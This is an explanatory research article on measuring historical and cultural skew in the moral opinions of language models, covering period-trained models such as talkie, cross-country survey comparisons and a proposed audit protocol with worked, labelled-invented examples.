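A question about interracial marriage invites an opinion on race, so Kocur also tested how often the Polish models would produce prejudice unprompted, giving them openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model named such a group in 320 of 2,577 continuations (12.4%), and the middle-sized model did so in 12.8%.

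A continuation can name a group without being prejudiced, so Kocur read 32 of the 320 continuations that named one, in random order and against a written standard, and judged three of them prejudiced. That is 9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 24%. If the 32 were typical, about 1.2% of all the continuations were prejudiced, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 3%. These figures cover prejudice against any group, not only antisemitism. They may understate how common prejudice was in the newspapers, because the openings came only from documents that named no group.

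Five modern language models then applied the same standard to 301 continuations that an earlier version of the screen had flagged. The highest rate of prejudice that any model's labels gave was 6.3 times the lowest. Anyone who plans to use a language model for this kind of judgment should first compare its labels with human readings.

The results were very different when Kocur named the subject. Given the newspaper phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness. The largest wrote in the style of a population study and invented its statistics, putting 700,000 foreign Jews in a province to which it had just given 82,000. Antisemitism was easy to elicit from these models but uncommon in their default output. A model can also imitate the form of a period argument, as the largest did here, without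 reproducing an argument that anyone made.

### The criticism of talkie

Polay, Farr and Jack, who work on history and archives, argue in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that talkie's presentation misleads the public. Their main objection is that the chatbot presents a narrow selection of published English as the voice of 1930. The corpus appears to leave out handwritten sources and other languages, and they expect that wealthy white men wrote most of it. When they asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered that it would not and that the races should be kept apart. They argue that a casual user has no reason to recognise such an answer as the view of one part of society.

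Farr met two of the developers five months before the release and asked how they would choose sources and acknowledge gaps. According to Polay and colleagues, the developers considered these questions outside the project's scope at that stage. The critics also object that the team has not published its training data. They say the public chatbot's only apparent safeguard is a filter that hides some messages behind a button labelled "Show it anyway", and they would prefer a warning that the answer is incomplete and gives a narrow view of the past.

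The developers gave practical reasons for their choices. David Duvenaud said on a podcast that the 1930 cutoff brought "almost zero legal headaches". The team are native English speakers and used English because checking the data requires close familiarity with the sources. They also resisted adding stronger moral guardrails, which they described as putting a thumb on the scale.

Levine and colleagues want to know whether a model can anticipate later events and inventions, whether it can learn to program from a few examples, and how much of what researchers believe about language models is really about the web. The corpus doesn't have to represent the population of 1930 for most of these purposes, but it does if the result is advertised as a conversation with the past.

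Polay and colleagues are right about talkie's narrowness, and their tests are not the only evidence. When Res Obscura asked 70 copies of talkie to describe themselves, nearly all were men, a surprising number lived in London, and their occupations included physician, journalist and gentleman. Stronger guardrails would stop the chatbot from repeating what a segregationist wrote, which may be a good reason to use them on a public website, but they would not add missing views, such as those of a Black teacher. Polay and colleagues themselves note that the sources needed for something close to the full archive do not exist in machine-readable form.

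In April 2026 the team planned to release a larger model that summer and to expand the corpus to more than a trillion tokens. Adding other languages was a high priority, partly to include more perspectives, and the team was developing OCR software for old print. It also hoped to replace Claude as the judge in post-training with a model trained only on period text. Polay and colleagues report that the team intends to work with historians on later versions. More text will help only if it comes from different kinds of author, since another few hundred billion tokens from the same libraries would mostly add books by the same kinds.

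### From a model's answer to a claim about the past

A model trained only on period text can give historians good leads about its corpus. If talkie repeatedly produces the same argument for capital punishment, that argument was probably common in the print it was trained on, and a historian can look for it in writing from the period. But the argument may appear nowhere in the corpus, or may combine the views of two writers who disagreed. Kocur released the training text for Wieszcz-XIX, and Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM's, so anyone can search those texts to check, but talkie's users can't do this while its corpus remains unpublished.

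If a model does not produce a view, we learn less about the corpus than if it does. The view may be missing from the corpus, but it may also be there in badly scanned type, in too few copies for the model to learn, or under a different name from the one in the prompt.

A model trained only on period text lacks the information needed to estimate what a whole population believed. Suppose such a model disapproves of married women's paid work in 80% of its answers, exactly matching its corpus, and men wrote nine-tenths of that corpus. If 85% of men and 35% of women disapproved, the corpus would show 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% disapproval, while the rate in a population with equal numbers of men and women would be 60%. If 80% of both sexes disapproved, the rate would be 80% in both the corpus and the population. The model would give the same answers in either case. Asking it to speak as a woman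 might help a little, but its answers would then draw on the few women who published and on dialogue that men wrote for women.

Göttlich and colleagues are more hopeful. They believe models like theirs could extend measures of attitudes back in time "in a rigorous and quantifiable way", although they cite a warning from a workshop participant, Ahmad, that such models condense archives shaped by unequal survival, digitisation and power. Their models allow a fairer test than talkie does. One version of Ranke-4B is trained on text up to 1939 and another on text up to 1946. Gallup was already polling by then, so researchers could compare each version's answers with polls from the last years of its text. They would first have to remove newspaper reports of those polls from the training text, because the model might otherwise have memorised the results. Even a close match in the 1940s would not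 show that a model trained on text up to 1913 was equally accurate, because who published and what survived had changed in between.

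## How mainstream models compare with other countries and earlier decades

Pollsters have surveyed people in dozens of countries since the 1980s, so researchers can compare a mainstream model's answers with people's actual opinions, which they can rarely do with talkie. Nearly all the models compared had been through post-training, and their answers therefore reflect the choices of developers and raters as well as the text they learned from.

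### Which countries the models match

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight post-trained models on questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people about politics, religion and ethics since 1981. Its seventh wave covers 66 countries and regions. The researchers kept 144 of that wave's 259 questions, leaving out, for example, those with a factual answer and those that only someone with personal experience could answer.

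They asked each model to predict what percentage of people would choose each option, based on its "understanding of how humans may respond", and did not name a country. The answers are therefore the model's default predictions about people in general, which may differ from the opinion it would give if asked for its own.

The researchers then scored how closely each prediction matched each country's real answers:

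similarity = average over all questions of 1 − W / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that people would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question asks how important family is, with four options from "very" to "not at all". A country splits 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and a model predicts 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. To match the model's prediction, 20% of people would have to move from the first option to the second, 10% from the second to the third, and 5% from the third to the fourth. W is therefore 0.35, and the similarity is 1 − 0.35/3, or about 0.88.

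Even a model that guessed uniformly, giving every option 25%, would score 0.75 in this example, so a difference of a few hundredths can matter.

GPT-5 had the highest average across all the countries, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile down to 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but its model scored only 0.82 for China.

Some countries are easy to match because their people give answers close to the world average. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues also scored the average of all the countries' answers against each country. For most countries, that average was a better match than the models were. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and matched a few other rich countries better. It matched most countries worse, including Chile and Mongolia, where its scores were high. Three of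 the eight models did not beat the average for any country.

The researchers suggest that the models match some countries better because so much online text is in English and Spanish. They acknowledge that the amount of text can't fully explain this, because Mongolia and Slovakia also scored surprisingly high.

The Western lean is an old finding for this field. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues gave psychological tests to GPT, presumably a post-trained version, since OpenAI mainly offered those by then. Its answers were most like those of people in Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. The resemblance weakened with cultural distance from these societies (a correlation of −0.70), which accounted for about half of the variation. Marginal Revolution's *Does GPT represent a triumph of WEIRD values?* (2023) reprints a summary by Joseph Henrich,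 one of the researchers, who says they measured distance from the United States and also used the World Values Survey.

Models can misjudge a country's moral norms even when the prompt names the country. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with a survey of 90,802 people. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the models included three post-trained versions of GPT, which had to predict how the average person in each country would answer. They overestimated moral concern in countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. In most countries, they underestimated how much people care about equality and about purity, which covers sanctity and the avoidance of degradation.

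These errors concern recoverability, since each prompt asked for a particular people's views. The survey was online, so its respondents may have been more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries. That should, if anything, have made them more like the people who write most web text.

### Asking in another language

If a model learned Vietnamese from text written by people in Vietnam, a prompt in Vietnamese might bring out their opinions. Liu and colleagues tested this in ten countries where the survey had used a single language. The table gives the average similarity for the eight post-trained models.

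| Country | Prompt in English | Prompt in the survey's language |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 |
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Russia | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.870 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Chile | 0.881 | 0.887 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 |

Prompting in the local language helped in every country, but least in the three Spanish-speaking ones. The researchers suggest that a Spanish prompt brings out the average opinion of all Spanish speakers, which is no better a guide to opinion in Uruguay than the answers to an English prompt.

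Telling the models in English to answer as someone from the country raised the score to 0.836 for China and 0.861 for Germany, almost exactly as much as changing the language did. Doing both raised the scores to 0.859 and 0.877. The mixture formula predicts this, because a named country and a foreign language are both evidence about who is speaking.

A model can match each country more closely without preserving the differences between countries. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a post-trained model, to rate how justifiable 13 things were from 1 to 10, including abortion, tax cheating and political violence. This time the model gave its own ratings. They asked each question ten times in every language used by the World Values Survey or its European counterpart.

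The model's answers varied with the language, though languages from the same family did not consistently get similar answers. The answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD countries differed less from the rest in the model's answers than in the surveys, mainly because the answers in all languages clustered around the levels typical of WEIRD countries on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. On political violence, however, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did.

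The method causes some of the shrinkage. To get one set of answers per country, Vicario and colleagues weighted the model's answers in each language by that language's share of the country's survey questionnaires. In Kenya, 86% of questionnaires were in English, so the model's answers for Kenya are mostly identical to those for Britain, even where Kenyans and Britons disagree. The weighting probably doesn't explain all of the shrinkage, because many of the non-Western countries share no survey language with a Western one.

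Zewail and colleagues also repeated their test in local languages. Dolan reports that they surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and prompted the models in languages such as Arabic and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western people.

Digital collections contain little text in many languages, which could explain these results. Another possible reason is that much of the web in less common languages is machine-translated from English. But a model could give Western answers in Arabic because its developers trained it to give similar answers in every language. Atari, who also worked on the study of 48 nations, told reporters that its results probably reflect both the training data and how developers make models acceptable as chatbots.

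### Base models against the same surveys

Testing base models is the obvious way to separate those two causes. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) included both kinds of model. It measured how much more probability each model assigned to sentences like "In Egypt, divorce is ethical" than to sentences like "In Egypt, divorce is unethical". It repeated this with five pairs of opposite terms, then correlated the results with the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey. Selected results follow.

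| Model | Stage | Parameters | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | Base | 117 million | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large | Base | 774 million | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| OPT | Base | 350 million | −0.16 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 | Apparently base | 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Dolly | Post-trained | 12 billion | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 | Post-trained | 70 billion | 0.04 | −0.04 |
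| Falcon | Post-trained | 40 billion | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 | Post-trained | 9 billion | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Post-trained | Undisclosed | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The highest correlations all came from post-trained models, but other post-trained models did no better than GPT-2, a 2019 model. The table doesn't show that post-training improved anything, because it doesn't compare any base model with its own post-trained version. Mohammadi and colleagues note that the models also differ in size and training data. They had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so they asked it for a rating instead.

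The strongly negative result for Llama 2 is also suspicious. A model of that size was surely trained on text in which people disapprove of stealing, so the comparison of probabilities may partly measure how common certain phrases are. A positive correlation can also mislead, because a model would produce one if it had learned only that people everywhere condemn bribery more than divorce, and nothing about individual countries.

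In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, some of the same researchers (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores of five small models, mostly base models, varied most between countries on the topics that really divide those countries. On the World Values Survey, the correlation between variation in the models' scores and variation in the survey's was slightly negative for all five models and never statistically significant. The models' scores also barely changed from one country to another, with an average variance of at most 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the survey, although the two kinds of score are not strictly comparable.

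None of these models had more than 774 million parameters, and a current base model would probably do much better, so the results are weak evidence about what large base models inherit. They do suggest that models this small don't accurately reflect moral opinions around the world, even without post-training.

### Opinion since 2005

The World Values Survey repeats many questions across waves, so Liu and colleagues could also test which years the models match best. They used 75 questions that appear in the fifth wave, which began in 2005, and in the sixth and seventh. Including the fourth wave would have left only 48 shared questions.

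The researchers plotted the results for two post-trained models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and both matched the latest wave best. They give two possible reasons: most people who rate replies for post-training hold present-day opinions, and the growth of social media and the mobile web has produced far more text in recent years. Because the experiment included no base models, the researchers can't separate the two explanations.

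The choice of countries may have exaggerated the trend. The researchers used the seventh and latest wave to select only countries that a model matched about as well as the worldwide average did, within 0.02. That left six countries for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Since the models usually did worse than the average, the rule favoured countries where a model happened to do well on that wave. Its scores on the other two waves would then tend to be lower even if the model were generally no closer to recent opinion than to earlier opinion.

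The three waves also cover less than twenty years, and nobody surveyed in them grew up before the twentieth century. A better fit to answers from 2020 than to those from 2005 would not show how much a model had learned about the opinions of 1850.

### Telling a modern model what year it is

The easiest way to get an old opinion from a modern model is to prompt it for one. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can ignore events after a date given in its instructions. They counted a success when the instruction made the model give the earlier answer or move towards it.

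Three post-trained models, including GPT-4o, succeeded about 82.5% of the time on 675 questions about facts, such as whether women could compete in Olympic shooting in 1956. On 303 questions about words, such as what "TikTok" meant before the app existed, they succeeded about 70% of the time.

The models did much worse when they had to ignore the consequences of an event that the question never mentioned. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them hadn't happened yet. The success rate on 689 such questions was only 19.2%. Reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%.

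Gao and colleagues did not test moral views, but many questions about them probably resemble the Olympics question. To give a typical 1925 opinion of sterilisation laws, a model has to ignore the Nazi crimes and everything later writers concluded from them, even though the question mentions neither. Better instructions may help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) presents recall-based prompting, which reduces leaks of later knowledge, but warns that it can't guarantee real forgetting.

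Style is also hard to control this way. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, Underwood and colleagues told GPT-4o the date of a passage from 1905–1914 and asked for a continuation in the same style. They used their dating program to compare the continuations with real passages, and measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.31 after seeing one example and 0.35 after seeing twenty. A small base model the researchers had trained only on books from 1880–1914 scored 0.006.

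Three experts also judged whether answers on subjects such as Alsace and beri-beri were plausible for a writer in 1914, and they accepted 64% of GPT-4o's answers. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of all answers included a remark that revealed later knowledge, such as that something was not yet known in 1914.

The experts found the task difficult. They agreed with each other 79% of the time, but since they accepted most answers, they would often have agreed by chance. One problem was deciding how ethnocentric an answer had to be to sound like it came from 1914. Present-day readers are also unsure of this standard, so a model that is too tolerant for its supposed date is hard to detect.

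### Speaking for a particular author

Victorians disagreed about India, so the question of what they thought about it has no single answer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test in which almost every question describes a specific source. The test has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The researchers began with a random selection from Harvard's scanned books and left out famous authors, whose words a model might have memorised. They then added sources that random selection tends to miss, including books by women, a formerly enslaved man's autobiography, and works published in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo.

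One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The prompt tells the model to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian army physician and nationalist historian, would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had introduced Western education, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report, which credits Macaulay. Both are real opinions from the period, so a model that can only imitate the style of the period will not reliably choose the right one.

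Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. When they could see a model's probabilities, they checked whether it assigned the real answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. This let them compare talkie's base version with its web-trained twin. They asked other models to answer in their own words, and a Claude model judged most of the harder answers by comparing them with real passages and wrong options. The table shows scores out of 100 for three kinds of task.

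| Model | Stage | Scoring | Filling gaps in a text | Writing a passage | Facts and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | Base | Probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's web-trained twin | Base | Probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| talkie | Post-trained | Own words | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | Post-trained | Own words | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | Post-trained | Own words | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
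| GPT-6 Astra | Post-trained | Own words | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence here that the date of the training text affects how well a model represents the past. Neither model was post-trained, so post-training can't explain the gap between them. Differences in genre and scan quality could still contribute.

Part of that gap is only style. Language models wrote many of the wrong answers, and a model trained on web pages tends to assign higher probability to their modern phrasing than to real period prose. The researchers fine-tuned a small modern base model, Qwen 2.5, on 14.6 million tokens of old books. Its score rose from 8.6 to 36.2 for filling gaps, close to talkie's, but only from 9.5 to 14.9 for writing, and the model did slightly worse on facts. Evidently, a model trained on a little old text learns how the period sounded much faster than it learns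 what a particular writer would have said.

When models had to answer in their own words, the recent commercial ones were far ahead. GPT-5.6 scored more than twice as high as talkie's chat version for writing passages. GPT-6 Astra's answers sounded closer to the right date, off by about 4 years on average compared with about 13 for talkie. A model that was trained on far more text and can reason about the period has a large advantage, even though most of that text is modern. Talkie's chat version scored higher than GPT-4o for writing, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

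The commercial models' success is evidence that prompting can recover the views of people in other countries and earlier decades. Each prompt gave a date and a nationality, or an author's outlook and occupation, so the scores don't measure what these models answer by default. To check whether these details matter, the researchers gave GPT-5.4, a post-trained model, the right questions with the wrong descriptions. Its score for writing passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it did use the descriptions, but much of its score didn't depend on knowing whose opinion it was meant to give.

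Even the best models fell well short of real passages, which average 90 on the writing scale. Underwood and colleagues found that models exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day norms. When models write dialogue for nineteenth-century novels, they fill it with "thee" and "thou", and they make female characters exaggeratedly pious. A model that had learned about Victorians largely from later descriptions would probably make this mistake, because later writers tend to mention what strikes them as strange. Post-training could also be responsible, since it gives all these models a recognisable style of their own. When the researchers showed reasoning models their own weak answers next to the real ones, the models picked the real one 71–84% of the time.

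The test has the same selection bias as its sources. The researchers point out that a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build. A model with a perfect score on the current test could imitate Basu and a Philadelphia fashion writer but still be unable to represent their servants' views.

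## How to audit a base model for historical skew

No one seems to have measured how far a base model's moral answers lean towards one era, how well the same model can state the views of other eras, and which step in the selection chain is responsible for the lean. Researchers have tried nearly all the methods such an audit needs, but separately, and mostly on assistants or present-day opinions. The protocol below combines those methods, and nobody has yet run it as a whole.

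1. Choose the debates, and publish the list, before looking at any of the model's answers.
2. Write about ten unfinished sentences for each debate, none containing a moral word.
3. Prepare further versions with era cues and in other languages.
4. Sample about 50 completions of each sentence at a temperature of 1.
5. Sort the completions into approval, disapproval and neither, with people checking a random sample.
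6. Compare the results with dated evidence of what people thought or wrote.

Yu and colleagues found that much of a model's moral outlook seems to form in pretraining, so the audit starts with the base model. A researcher can then test the post-trained version on the same debates.

### Debates and prompts

Choosing the debates before reading the model's answers removes the temptation to keep those on which it sounds old-fashioned. Debating handbooks from the period are a useful source because they list what people argued about at the time, including quarrels since forgotten that a selection based on what shocks people today would miss. *Pros and Cons*, for example, first published in London in 1896, set out the arguments on both sides of the controversies of its day. The researcher could draw debates from such a book at random and add some questions on which opinion has hardly changed, such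 as whether a shopkeeper may use false weights. If a model gives strange answers to these unchanged questions too, the problem is probably not historical skew.

Each prompt should name an act and stop before the verdict, as in the twelve-question study of talkie. Yakura and colleagues wrote two to five candidate sentences per question and tried them on the model. One version about married women's work led talkie to continue with a verb instead of a judgment. Such trials are necessary, but the researcher should check only whether the sentence produces a judgment, not which judgment, and should discard the trial answers. When Yakura and colleagues continued the sentence with "because" to get a reason, talkie repeated its verdict, but starting a new sentence with "The reason is that" solved the problem.

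Invented prompts for one debate might look like this:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| No era | For a wife to take a paid job when her husband earns enough is |
| New wording | If a man can keep his family, his wife's going out to work for wages is |
| Era cue | The Evening Courier, 12 March 1909. Letters to the Editor. For a wife to take a paid job when her husband earns enough is |
| French | Pour une femme mariée, travailler contre un salaire quand son mari gagne assez est |

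Only prompts without an era cue measure the default answer. The mixture formula predicts that a dated heading will shift answers towards its period. The size of that shift is a rough sign of how easily a prompt can bring out the older view. The researcher should use several headings, in case one has an unusual effect.

### Sampling and classifying answers

The method used to choose a model's answers can change the results by more than the differences an audit is trying to detect. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four post-trained models. When a version of Mistral reasoned before answering and the program sampled its replies, the mean squared difference from American answers was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the program always took the most likely next token, the difference was 0.188.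 By the same measure, Germany and Iran differ by 0.069. Libovický recommends taking dozens of samples.

Extra wordings are worth more than extra samples, though. If W wordings each get n completions, the variance of the average approval rate is about

σ²/W + p(1 − p)/(W × n)

where p is the approval rate and σ is its standard deviation from one wording to another. Suppose p is 70% and σ is 20 percentage points. Ten wordings with 50 completions each give a standard error of 6.6 points. Doubling the completions lowers it only to 6.5, while doubling the wordings lowers it to 4.7.

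The researcher has to read the completions to sort them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) review studies of this kind in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values in Large Language Models* and warn that different ways of extracting an answer can give conflicting results. Many studies measure only the probability of an answer letter such as "A" or "B". If the prompt is an unfinished sentence, the researcher can instead classify the words the model produces.

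The people who check the labels should not know which prompt or model a completion came from. They will sometimes disagree. When three people used Yakura and colleagues' rules to score 60 answers from 0 to 5, they gave identical scores only 58% of the time, although they never differed by more than a point. Labeling a completion as approving or disapproving should be easier, but "unusual" or "a sign of the times" may fit neither label.

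### Two measures

The audit's measure of default answers is their distance from the opinions of each era:

D(e) = ½ Σᵥ |m(v) − rₑ(v)|

Here m(v) is the share of the model's completions that give verdict v, and rₑ(v) is the share of people in era e who gave it. D is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the era, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The Wasserstein distance works better for answers on an ordered scale.

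For recoverability, the researcher takes a passage of advocacy text that the model did not train on and calculates its log-likelihood per byte, which is the bits-per-byte score from the leak tests with the sign reversed:

ℓ(d | c) = log₂ p(d | c) / B

where d is the passage, B is its length in bytes, and c is a heading that gives its date and the kind of author. A value closer to zero means that the model predicts the passage better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair between models that cut text into tokens differently.

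Raw scores would still penalise whichever side has the odder spelling or the worse scans. To correct for this, the researcher also scores passages on unrelated subjects from the same publications:

Rₖ = average ℓ of advocacy for side k − average ℓ of other text from the same sources

Another control is to score each passage twice, once after a heading that names its own side and once after a heading that names the opposing side. The spelling and misprints are the same both times, so the difference between the scores mostly reflects how well the model connects each side with its arguments. Yakura and colleagues ran a similar check by pairing completions with the wrong sentence openings, which raised Talkie's average loss per token from 4.6 to 5.4.

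If the test compares a real passage with alternatives, the alternatives should come from opponents writing in the same period. Otherwise, modern phrasing can mislead models trained on web text, some of which scored below chance on the test by Underwood and colleagues.

Memorisation can also inflate the scores. The researcher can search an open corpus for each passage. If the corpus is closed, a test that Underwood and colleagues used can partly rule out memorisation. They took 60 short passages from 16 little-known books, blanked out names that nobody could guess, and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. Newly transcribed pamphlets would be safer still, provided nobody had reprinted or quoted them at length.

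### Married women's paid work

Gallup asked Americans in 1936 whether they approved of a married woman earning money "in business or industry" if her husband could support her. 18% approved and 72% disapproved. By 1969, 55% approved and 40% disapproved. In a 1998 National Opinion Research Center survey, reported in Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women*, 81% approved and 18% disapproved.

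The model's figures in the table are invented. They represent 500 completions from ten wordings without an era cue. The last column leaves out answers that took neither side.

| Source | Approve | Disapprove | Neither | Distance from model | Distance without "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (invented) | 60% | 25% | 15% | – | – |
| 1936 poll | 18% | 72% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 1969 poll | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
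| 1998 poll | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With all the answers included, the model is closest to 1969. Without "neither", its approval rate is 71% and it is closest to 1998. Leaving "neither" out is defensible, because a person with no opinion has little in common with a completion that merely describes working wives. But if wordings vary as much as in the earlier calculation, a 95% interval for the model's approval rate runs from about 56% to 86%. That includes both the 1969 and 1998 figures (58% and 82% without "neither"), but not the 1936 figure of 20%. The researcher can therefore conclude that the default is far from 1936, but not which later poll it resembles most. Approval was 88% in October 2025, according to YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today*, so the invented model may also lag somewhat behind the present public.

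The poll figures need checking too. The Palimpsest's *Gallups galore* reprints the 1936 result from Gallup's collected volumes with a shorter question and 82% answering no. That figure may count people without an opinion as opponents. Our World in Data's *What percentage of the US public approves of working wives?* (2017) warns that the wording varied between surveys before 1972.

Gallup's early samples were also unrepresentative by design. The company wanted to predict elections, so it interviewed fewer people from groups that seldom voted. Berinsky, Powell and colleagues (2011), in *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, report that a Gallup sample from December 1940 was 33% women, 3% African American and 12% Southern, compared with 50%, 9% and 25% in the census. They corrected for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups. In a hypothetical case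 where 26% of women and 14% of men approved of working wives, a sample with 33% women would show 18% approval instead of the true 20%. An error of that size would not affect the comparison with 1936, but the sampling skew could affect comparisons on questions that divided Black and white Americans or the South and the North.

A bigger difficulty is that the question changed meaning over the decades. PBS's *Women at Work* explains that in the early twentieth century people often thought a working wife was taking a job from another family's breadwinner, while by the end of the century one income was usually not enough. George Gallup suggested that the shortage of jobs in the Depression may have lowered approval in 1936. A later survey supports him. When the General Social Survey asked in 1977 about working wives "if there is a limited number of jobs" (the *feworkif* question), 62% disapproved.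 With the usual wording, disapproval was 34% in 1972 and 24% in 1982, according to SSRIC, a social science teaching council at California State University. A period-only model that failed to reproduce the 1936 figure might therefore still have learned the period's views of marriage accurately.

To measure recoverability, the researcher needs unseen text from both sides. Coyle (1928), a book from the Woman's Press with chapters on the working wife's husband, home and children, is a possible source for supporters' arguments. Someone would have to pick out the passages that argue for a side, since several chapter titles are open questions. The book also includes material first printed in the *Atlantic Monthly* and *Collier's*, so removing it from a corpus could still leave some of its text in the magazines. Sermons and letters to newspapers could supply the opposing arguments. These scores are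 again invented:

| Side | Advocacy text | Other text from the same sources | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| For wives' paid work | −1.00 | −0.97 | −0.03 |
| Against | −1.20 | −1.15 | −0.05 |

The opponents' text scores 0.20 worse before correction but only 0.02 worse after it, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the text was written and printed. The model could still be worse at connecting the opponents with their arguments, even though it predicts their prose almost as well as the supporters'. This would be the case if a heading naming the correct side improved the score by 0.04 for supporters' passages but only 0.01 for opponents'.

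### Evidence from before opinion polls

For debates that ended before the 1930s, the researcher has to use evidence that people left for other reasons.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | How many voters supported each side | People without the vote, and voters' reasons |
| Petitions | How many people would sign, including some who could not write | Those who were content with the law |
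| Laws | What legislators would enact | Whether the public agreed or obeyed |
| Pamphlets | Which arguments writers made | People who did not publish |
| Court records | How witnesses and juries judged real conduct | Conduct that nobody took to court |

A referendum is the closest substitute for a poll. New York's voters, all of them men, rejected women's suffrage in 1915 and approved it in 1917, so the two votes give dated figures for male opinion. But Berinsky and colleagues note that state and county election results cannot explain why particular groups voted as they did. Petitions include people lower on the social scale. Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792, but people who didn't object to the trade had little reason to organise one, so the signatures don't show what percentage of the public opposed it.

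Court records sometimes reveal moral views that nobody published. Eighteenth-century English juries could save a thief from hanging by valuing the stolen goods at 39 shillings when the death penalty began at 40. Enough such verdicts would be evidence that jurors thought the punishment too harsh, whatever the pamphlets argued. But jurors were men of some property, so they did not represent the population either.

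Any of these references can make the audit circular. If a researcher compares a model with digitised pamphlets, and the same libraries supplied both the pamphlets and the training text, the model may match the pamphlets because both have the same gaps. A reference can reveal only losses that it doesn't share. In the invented society from the earlier selection chain example, view A ended with 7% of the corpus. Suppose a model also gives view A in 7% of its answers. Its distance from the digitised text (14% for view A) is 0.07, which looks good. Its distance from a complete list of publications (29%) is 0.22, and from a referendum in which everyone voted (80%) it is 0.73.

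Which reference to use therefore depends on which loss the researcher wants to measure. A referendum includes voters who never published anything, so it can show what the corpus lost at the authorship step. A publishers' directory, like the one Beelen and colleagues used for Victorian newspapers, lists titles that nobody has scanned, so it can show what later steps removed. Using both would show roughly where the gap arose.

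Modern surveys also change their methods. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, notes that the General Social Survey interviewed people face to face until 2020 and mainly over the web from 2022. Some of the apparent change in recent opinion may come from people answering more candidly on a screen.

### Finding which step caused the skew

To find the cause of a large distance, the researcher has to compare models that are alike except for their training text. The best existing pair is talkie and its web-trained twin, which exists for such controlled comparisons, according to its model card (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*).

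The two models' training texts still differ in genre and print quality as well as age. Levine and colleagues isolated one of these factors by comparing human and OCR transcriptions of the same texts. They measured only how efficiently the models learned, but a researcher could also ask such models moral questions. If the answers differed, scanning errors would be the cause, not the choice of texts.

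The same approach works for filters. A researcher could take an open corpus, prepare it again without the toxicity filter, and train a model on each version. Because the version without the filter contains more text, the comparison depends on how much of it is used. Training both models on the same number of tokens measures the effect of changing the mix, while training each on all of its text also measures the effect of having more. Each version needs several training runs with different random starting points, because two models trained on the same text will not give exactly the same answers.

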